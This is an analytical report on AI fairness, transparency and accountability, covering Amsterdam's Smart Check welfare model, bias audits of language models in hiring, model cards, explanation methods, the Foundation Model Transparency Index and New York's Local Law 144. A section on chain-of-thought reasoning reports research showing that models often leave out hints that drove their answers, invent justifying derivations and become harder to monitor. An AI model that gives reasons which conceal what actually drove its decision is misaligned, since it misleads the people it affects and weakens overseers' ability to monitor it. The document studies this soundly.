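To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the applications that investigators had considered worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. This weakened the association in the training data between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and errors.

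On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in precision grew, and so did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not examined.

The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once if base rates differ between groups, but a model that makes fewer mistakes overall can narrow several of the gaps together. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole and writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

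In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April to July, Lighthouse Reports to June to August.) The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than a caseworker at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

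Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the model greatly overestimated how common errors were. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the margin of error would have been about three points, more than the difference between the two rates. With higher rates of wrong flags, chance would be a less likely explanation.

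Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

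### Did the procedure fail?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot a failure because the model was both biased and ineffective. The procedure did fail to produce a fair and useful model, but it stopped a bad one from staying in use, which is also a purpose of testing. The city had chosen its measure in advance and kept measuring after the launch, and someone with the authority to end the project acted on the results. The executive in the ranking-tool example could have read the same kind of report and launched anyway.

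Flags in the pilot had real consequences, and some people faced investigations they shouldn't have. The procedure could also rule out only Smart Check, because nobody had set a level of bias at which the city would have to stop using caseworkers. After the pilot, the city returned to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has repeatedly postponed it.

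The more serious weakness is that the procedure had no step at which the city could reject the project outright. A year before the pilot, the Participation Council said the project should not go ahead. The city took its suggestions about variables but went ahead anyway. City council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as what counts as bias belong to politics or ethics and can't be put "into a checkbox". The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, thought the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to a fundamentally bad idea.

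De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported the project, and he may have been right. But if a city consults people whose objection can't change its decision, it should at least have to record why it overruled them.

### Choices that come before any measure

Every figure in the Smart Check tests depended on earlier decisions, which no fairness measure could check.

The city first had to choose a target for the model to predict. "Investigation worthy" covers both fraud and honest mistakes, and it treats applicants as a source of possible losses. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. For the ranking tool, the target could be whether past recruiters would have shortlisted an applicant, how a manager would rate her after a year, or whether she would still work there after three. Each target would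 produce a different shortlist, and testing the shortlists for equal error rates wouldn't show a team which target was right.

The next difficulty is the labels, the recorded answers from which the model learns. Amsterdam used 3,400 past investigations and admitted that its staff's labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been harsher on one group, the model could learn to suspect that group, and a test based on the same labels might not reveal it. COMPAS has a similar problem, because researchers can see who was arrested again but not who reoffended. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

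Labels can even create the difference in base rates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups made an error, but investigators found 180 of the errors in the first group and only 90 in the second. The recorded base rates would be 18% and 9%, so the measures would conflict even though both groups made errors at the same rate. If a tool correctly flagged one of the 110 undetected errors in the second group, that flag would count as a false positive.

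Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Amsterdam corrected for nationality but not for gender or parenthood. De Zwart warned that a model that was fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing groups further, for example by both race and sex, can increase the largest difference in base rates but never reduce it. It also leaves fewer people in each group to test on. Lighthouse Reports examined age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood. If each had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and the pilot's 1,600 applications would average 50 per combination.

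Finally, the testers need to know who belongs to which group. Smart Check shows that leaving nationality out of a model doesn't make it fair. The city needed to know people's nationality both to discover the bias and to correct it. Data protection law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse Reports individual records, so its reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. This protected the applicants' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the officials' figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

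### General-purpose language models

Smart Check had one task and one population, the people who applied for benefits in Amsterdam. A company can now use a general-purpose language model to rank job applicants, while other customers use the same model to write emails and answer medical questions. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can make such a model fair in general, even by a single measure.

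Fairness is hard to turn into a procedure partly because a model may be used on different populations. Base rates and error rates describe a particular group of people, so a model that is fair in one city may not be fair in the next. Different uses also call for different treatment of the same information. A bank may have to ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor often needs to know it, so a developer who removed everything related to sex from a model would make it worse at medicine. Leaving out sensitive information is also close to impossible, since language models can often guess a writer's age, sex or location from ordinary text. Finally, two models that are each fair may form an unfair system when one uses the other's output.

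Anthis and colleagues also maintain that common fairness measures can't be reconciled in the real world "even to an approximation". That is too strong for narrow tools, given what Bell and colleagues found for small differences in base rates, but the argument about general-purpose models doesn't depend on it. Anthis and colleagues advise testing a model in each context where people use it. This makes the problem more manageable for the hiring company, because its applicants are a definite population and it can compare their shortlisting rates.

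Recent experiments suggest that such tests have to be very specific. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of 14 language models, each tested on 24,024 pairs of applications with names that suggested different races. The direction of the bias reversed between generations of models. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured male ones, while models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour female ones. A company that tested its tool for bias against Black applicants and then upgraded the model could end up with a tool biased against white applicants.

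Small changes to the task can also change how much bias a model shows. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), instructions not to discriminate reduced bias almost to zero in simple hiring tests. But when the researchers added background about Meta, three leading models showed a racial bias of 6–9%, again in favour of Black candidates. The bias disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning, then returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) makes the general point that an audit's design can affect the results about as much as the demographic bias it is supposed to detect.

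These audits also measure less than Amsterdam's did. When two résumés differ only in the name, any consistent difference in treatment must come from the name, which is good evidence of discrimination. But the applicants are fictional, so the auditors can't know which of them would have done the job well and therefore can't calculate precision or error rates.

General tests of bias are even weaker evidence. Some use questions that don't contain enough information to answer, and a fair model should respond that the answer can't be determined. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the six models it tested did so, but warns that this isn't sufficient evidence of fairness. When the questions did contain the answer, stereotypes still affected the models' accuracy. *HALF* (2025) argues that most such tests have little connection to how people use the models,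 and proposes giving more weight to uses where a mistake does more harm.

People also disagree about whether a fair model should treat groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when to distinguish between groups. For example, compulsory military service in the United States applies to men but not women, so a model that gives both the same answer is wrong. Their tests showed that existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at drawing these distinctions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation, which is that models may recognise the difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Models did significantly better on four sets of test questions when the researchers had them identify the relevant differences before deciding.

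Splitting the task helps a model apply a distinction that people already accept, as with military service, but people still disagree about many distinctions in hiring. A model could ignore a career gap like the one in the IEEE 7000 example, allow for it, or count it against the applicant. The company has to decide which treatment is fair before it can test whether the model follows it.

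## Why is transparency hard to turn into a procedure?

Transparency is harder to put into practice than it looks, because charter writers use the word for at least four things: telling people that AI is in use, documenting data and models, explaining a decision to the person it affects, and giving auditors access to the system. Each has its own audience, and a company can do one well and neglect the others.

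### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's software refuses her. Several people might want information about this software:

- Before she applies, the woman may want to know that software will judge her application, so that she can ask for a person instead. One sentence on the form would be enough.
- The bank bought the software from a supplier, and its data scientist needs to know whose loans the model learned from. If they were all loans to salaried employees, he should hesitate to use it for freelancers.
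- After the refusal, the woman needs a reason that she can check or do something about.
- An auditor who suspects that the bank refuses too many women needs thousands of past applications, their outcomes and a way to run the model on test cases.

The supplier's technical documents won't show the woman why the bank refused her. Her refusal letter won't help the auditor much, because each of the bank's letters could be accurate without revealing the pattern across all of them. If the auditor has to keep the bank's data confidential, the woman may learn nothing from the audit.

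Even telling people that AI is in use, the simplest of the four tasks, requires a definition of what counts as use. Under the Montreal Declaration, people should know when they are talking to a machine, but this rule doesn't settle whether the bank must tell the woman about software that only makes a recommendation, which a clerk then approves.

### Datasheets and model cards

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each one, listing its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data used to train models. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and how others should use it. For example, they say whether the data is a representative sample and whether the people in it consented.

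The researchers wanted creators to read all the questions before collecting any data. If a supplier notices at that stage that its sample has no freelancers, it can still add some, whereas later it can only admit the omission. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, unlike the "Did you...?" questions in the European assessment list.

A model card is a similar document for a trained model. *MetaGAI* (2026) credits the idea to Mitchell and colleagues (2019) and lists the usual contents: intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. The card for the loan model might give separate error rates for employees and freelancers. Both kinds of document depend on their authors' honesty, and Gebru and colleagues did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains.

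Most of the evidence on how developers fill in these documents comes from Hugging Face, a website where they share models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% of the nearly 75,000 models there had a model card in October 2022, and that those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% one on evaluation and 2.0% one on environmental impact. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, but only 39% of them had a section on limitations.

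Datasets show a similar pattern. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But in those top 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

Both surveys searched for keywords or section titles, so they could have missed information under an unusual heading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, including 97 for information about usage. A bank comparing ten models would have the same difficulty finding information.

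Developers mostly document what others need to run a model, and give much less of the information needed to decide whether to use it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had a card by January 2026, but that the cards' quality was highly uneven. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a review by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on how ethically developers had sourced their models, and every card got zero for information on fair wages.

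Mamirov and colleagues blame the effort documentation takes, fear of helping competitors, poor coordination between teams, rival templates, and the lack of anyone to check the result. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because in an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation in about 40 minutes each. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models. But that is only the time needed to write down what somebody already knows. Measuring the loan model's error rate for freelancers could take months if nobody recorded which borrowers were freelancers.

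Developers could save time by automating the documentation, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tests this with a language model. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted creators to reflect on what they were doing. Whether to automate probably depends on which question the documentation is answering. Software is better than people at recording emissions, and 542 of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found apparently came from tools that also build the models. But a tool that writes the datasheet after the supplier has collected its data can't prompt anyone to go back and include the freelancers.

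### Explaining one decision

Suppose the bank uses a simple formula. An applicant's score is her income, plus two points for each year in her current job, minus her debt, with income and debt in thousands of euros. An applicant needs 40 points. The woman earns €30,000, has been in her job for five years and owes €3,000, so she scores 30 + 10 − 3 = 37.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with €3,000 more income you would have been accepted". The woman can understand this without seeing the formula. But she would also have got the loan with no debt, or with another 18 months in her job. The bank has to choose which of these to tell her, and there's no neutral way to decide whether €3,000 of income is a smaller change than 18 months of work.

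Each of these explanations also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the woman finds a new job that pays €3,000 more, her years in the job go back to zero and her score falls to 30. The bank may also have changed its formula by the time she applies again.

Post-hoc explanation methods instead estimate how much each input influenced an output that the model has already produced. Nobody needs them for a formula this simple, but a neural network may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its developers can't follow. Some methods change each input slightly and measure how much the score moves. Others compare the applicant with a reference, such as the average applicant, and divide the difference in scores among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant scores 48. The two approaches would then give these results:

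| Input | The woman | Average applicant | Points gained or lost if her figure changes by 10% | Points due to her difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €32,000 | 3.0 | −2 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 10 | 1.0 | −10 |
| Debt | €3,000 | €4,000 | 0.3 | +1 |

By the first method, income matters most. By the second, the main reason for her low score is her short time in the job. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The result also depends on which applicants she is compared with. If the bank compared her with applicants under 30, who had spent an average of three years in their jobs, her five years would count as four points in her favour. A bank that doesn't want to give a certain reason could therefore look for a method that doesn't produce it.

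Methods can disagree for further reasons when the model is more complex. Some fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour for similar applicants, and the result depends on how similar they have to be. If debt only matters when income is low, each method needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between debt and income. Methods that change one input at a time may also test the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

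*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Among the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make the letter easier to write, but two methods that agree can both misrepresent the model.

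The bank could avoid estimating anything by using a formula that people can read, much as Amsterdam chose an inspectable model for Smart Check. It would still have to choose what to emphasise in the letter, but the woman could check the arithmetic herself.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the bank used such a model to assess applications, it could read this reasoning, which often resembles a careful loan officer's explanation. But the text may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it does.

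Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model changes its answer. If it does, but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. So if a clerk's note in the file tipped the decision against the woman, she might receive a well-argued letter that blames her income and never mentions the note.

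Another test is to delete a step of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tried this on 16 leading models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the results of the hint experiments, because a model may be able to work out the deleted step again.

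A model's stated reasoning also seems less reliable on easy tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the right answer, but can otherwise be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. A model can probably decide many loan applications without such reasoning, so the reasons it states for refusing one may not be the real ones.

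Incomplete reasoning can still help someone monitor a model for signs of misbehaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" and found that models can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because they omit key factors. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first standard model release to include a measure of how much the reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI later reported a notable decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish results, but Anthropic defines the concepts differently, which makes the companies' results hard to compare.

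### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources that went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data.

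For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the rest by discussion and sent each company its scores. Companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports on them | Average score | Highest score |
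|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

These averages are less comparable than they look. Much of the rise in 2024 happened because companies prepared their own reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers made the test stricter, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. They also added four companies, two of which got the lowest score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Companies that didn't submit one scored about half as high as those that did, partly because outsiders can't find everything.

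The 17-point fall therefore doesn't mean that companies became that much more secretive, but some did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides better evidence of a decline because it applied the same 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 model releases. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. A model could also lose indicators without its score changing. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained three indicators and lost three others. The study covered only models that anyone can download, so its results don't show whether closed models followed the same trend.

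In the 2025 index, IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, meeting only 15% of the indicators on its properties, such as its size and languages. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so customers can't tell whether a model scored well because it was trained on the questions.

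A high score shows that a company answered the researchers' questions, not that its model is good. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that low scores on its own scorecard reflect a lack of public information and aren't evidence of misconduct. The index also covers developers rather than the businesses that use their models, so a bank could buy its model from IBM and still refuse the woman without giving a reason.

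### The costs of disclosure

Companies give several reasons for secrecy. In the 2025 index, Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt that data, and that computing power figures could help competitors and "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

Wan and colleagues doubt that such concerns explain most of the secrecy, because IBM met every indicator on the resources behind its model. This shows that a company can survive full disclosure, but IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and a company that spends far more on its methods may have more to lose. Security is also a weaker reason to withhold some kinds of information than others. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cited security as a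 reason to withhold other information.

Privacy is a more obvious problem for the bank, which can't publish the data its model learned from because that data contains other customers' incomes and debts. The bank may also worry that applicants will game a published formula by improving their scores without reducing the risk, for example by borrowing from a lender that doesn't report its loans. But if the woman pays off her debt to get the loan, she does become a safer borrower. The bank could therefore be fairly open about inputs it can verify.

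Most of these drawbacks depend on who receives the information. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the bank's records and formula without exposing customers or helping anyone game the system.

### Does disclosure change anything?

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that information is little use to people who can't act on it. If every bank uses the same software and none accepts appeals, the woman gains nothing from knowing why she was refused. Model cards have a similar problem. Mamirov and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to check whether documentation is complete or accurate, and regulators lack the tools to do so on a large scale.

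Even when the people affected by a system cannot use the information disclosed about it, somebody else may be able to. Lighthouse Reports could expose the biases in Smart Check because Amsterdam cooperated, though few benefit applicants could have analysed the figures. Customers can also put pressure on suppliers. The three highest-scoring companies in the 2025 index sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks.

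But business customers ask about what matters to them. A bank will want to know whether a model is accurate and whether using it could get the bank sued. It has less reason to ask whether the people who labelled the data were paid fairly. It also has little reason to care whether a rejected applicant understands her letter, unless she can act on it. Suppose the letter mentions a €3,000 debt that she paid off last month. Her correct score is 40, and she should get the loan. Whether she does depends on whether anyone at the bank is required to correct the mistake.

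## Why is accountability hard to assign and enforce?

The bank will correct its mistake about the paid-off debt only if someone can make it do so. Accountability is a relation in which one party has to explain its conduct and another can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. If the woman complains to a financial ombudsman, for example, the ombudsman can ask for the bank's records, find that it counted a debt that no longer existed, and order it to reconsider. The ombudsman needs access to the records to check the bank's explanation, and the power to give orders to make the bank act on the finding.

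Many definitions of accountability don't specify to whom someone is accountable. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), for example, defines it as being "responsible or answerable for a system, its behavior and its potential impacts". The charters' principles have the same gap. Those from Asilomar, Montreal and Dumfries House indicate roughly who should answer for a system, but not who may question them or what happens if the answer is bad. AI4People came closer to filling the gap by proposing an ombudsperson and compulsory insurance, but only in its recommendations to governments.

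### Many hands

Even the party that should be held accountable can be hard to identify. Political theorists call it the "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

Suppose a hospital's ranking tool rejects a well-qualified nurse because she trained abroad. Five parties had a hand in this, and each has a defence:

- The data supplier sold a collection of past applications, nearly all from people who trained locally, and never claimed otherwise.
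- The model developer wrote in the model card that it had not tested the model on foreign qualifications.
- A software firm adapted the model for hospitals and passed the model card on.
- The hospital relied on the software firm, which had sold the same tool to 30 other hospitals.
- The recruiter who approved the rejection saw a score of 41 and a cut-off of 55, and had no reason to doubt either.

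All five statements could be true. As Raji and colleagues point out, borrowing from safety engineering, decisions that are each correct in their own limited context can still cause a failure when they interact.

A law could make one party liable to the nurse regardless of what the others did. If the hospital were liable, she would know whom to sue, and the hospital could try to recover what it paid her from the software firm. But to do that, the hospital would need information that only its suppliers have. Employers have a similar problem with hiring software. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), neither the employer nor the auditor it hires usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its model.

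The nurse would have even less information. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies employment disputes by how much evidence the people affected could obtain. They obtained none in the listed claims against Uber, Lyft and LinkedIn, and all three claims failed. Arbitration agreements, which keep disputes out of court, also played a part in the Uber and Lyft cases, so missing evidence can't fully explain the failures. The list also includes *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit against a software vendor rather than an employer, which was still under way.

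General-purpose models add more companies to the chain of responsibility. The company that trains a language model may not know that anyone will use it to rank nurses. Another company may adapt the model, a third may build hiring software on it, and a fourth may run that software for the hospital. If the first company updates its model, the ranking can change even though nobody at the hospital has changed anything.

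AI agents make accountability even harder to assign and enforce. Suppose an agent reads the nurse's application, looks her up in a register of licences, fails to find her because the register spells her name differently, and doesn't invite her. The fault could lie with the model, the hospital's instructions or the register. There may also be no moment at which anybody decided to reject her, but employment discrimination law, as Wright and colleagues note, concentrates on moments when an employer evaluates or decides about someone. Unless the agent's operator keeps a log of each step, the nurse may be unable to show that such a moment occurred.

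### Internal audit

An audit makes someone responsible for asking questions about a system before it harms anyone. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a five-stage audit that a company's own staff could carry out before launching a product. They combined practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and illustrated the method with an imaginary consulting firm that has two clients, one wanting a photo booth triggered by smiles and the other a tool to screen for child abuse.

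1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and which of the company's principles apply. They produce an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built what and interview these people. They produce a map of the people involved and an overview of the system, and start a list of ways it could fail, with the effects of each. For the child-abuse tool, a false alarm may separate a family, and a missed case may end in a child's death.
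3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the datasheets, model cards and design documents, using a checklist to find out what is missing. For the photo booth, they learn that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail in the ways they listed. They produce test results and a chart that ranks each risk by its likelihood and severity. The smile detector turns out to work less well for some groups.
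5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. They also produce a file on the history of the design and a summary report. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, while the company might cancel the child-abuse tool.

This method helps with the problem of many hands, at least within one company, because the second stage leaves a record of who contributed what. Internal auditors can also examine training data and unfinished models while it is still cheap to change or abandon the product.

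The main limitation of internal auditors is that they work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they examine, and warn that audits could become a way of managing the company's reputation. Internal auditors can ask the questions that accountability requires, but their managers usually decide what to do about the answers, and ethics staff often lack the authority to stop a launch.

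The method also doesn't specify which systems deserve an audit or what counts as passing. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they don't offer any. Both clients in the paper are imaginary, so it explains how an audit would work but gives no evidence that audits change products. Internal audits control risks in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but those industries also have regulators who can ground a plane or withdraw a drug.

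### External audit

An outside auditor can publish an embarrassing result without a manager's approval. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, it can choose a more lenient one next year. An auditor appointed by a regulator, or a journalist the company doesn't pay, is more independent.

More independent auditors often have less access. Raji and colleagues point out that external auditors can usually observe only a system's outputs, often after those outputs have affected people. A researcher could send the hospital's tool pairs of applications that differ only in where the nurse trained, and find that it favors nurses who trained locally. But she couldn't tell whether the supplier's data or the software firm's changes caused this, so she wouldn't know who should fix it.

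External auditors of AI also lack agreed standards. An accountant who audits a company's books can compare them with detailed accounting rules, and another accountant can check the work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools let the auditor decide most of the method, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same tool and reach different conclusions.

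Internal and external audits can support each other, because an internal audit produces documents that an outsider can later examine. This works only if someone can demand the documents.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day. These duties apply to employers and employment agencies but not to the vendors that lease the software to most of them, because the city has no power over developers based elsewhere.

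The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The retrained ranking tool shortlisted 18% of men and 13% of women, so its impact ratio for women is 13/18, or 0.72. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The manager who wanted the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's was proposing the same test.

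Local Law 144 doesn't include the four-fifths rule or any other minimum impact ratio. The company could publish its ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply and a rejected applicant might quote the figure in court.

For hiring tools that give scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. This may have little to do with how employers use the scores. If a company interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still get hardly any interviews.

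Auditors may also combine data from several employers and jobs. Suppose a hospital group uses one tool for two jobs:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 67% |
| Managers | 60 of 300 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 60% |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 132 of 400 (33%) | 110% |

Women do much worse than men in each job but slightly better in the combined figures, because most women applied to be nurses and the tool shortlists more people for that job. An audit of the combined data would give women an impact ratio of 1 and men 0.91. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance on this point because its worked example appears to combine all the data across positions and even employers.

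### What the audits contained

Wright and colleagues tested compliance a few months after the law took effect. They trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire graduates of one university, so the rates may differ for jobs such as warehouse work.

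The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two hospitals could use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than the interview would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets these conditions, and outsiders can't observe that use. An employer without a published audit may have no tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

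Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. The fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help start one. This may explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios the students found were below 0.8. Employers with bad results may have kept them private or stopped using the tool.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports after a search of more than a year. The results were less favourable, with 53% of the audits containing at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The data also had serious problems. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about how the tool treats people.

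A more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits, was that some applicants hadn't stated their sex or race. Suppose a tool shortlists 100 of 500 men (20%) and 72 of 400 women (18%), an impact ratio of 0.9 for women. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 72 of 500, or 14.4%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognise that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share was 28%.

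Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had given a tool a failing result.

### Who enforced the law?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, mostly by responding to complaints. A rejected applicant can't sue under the law herself. She may not know that an employer used a tool, because the employer may not have given her the required notice.

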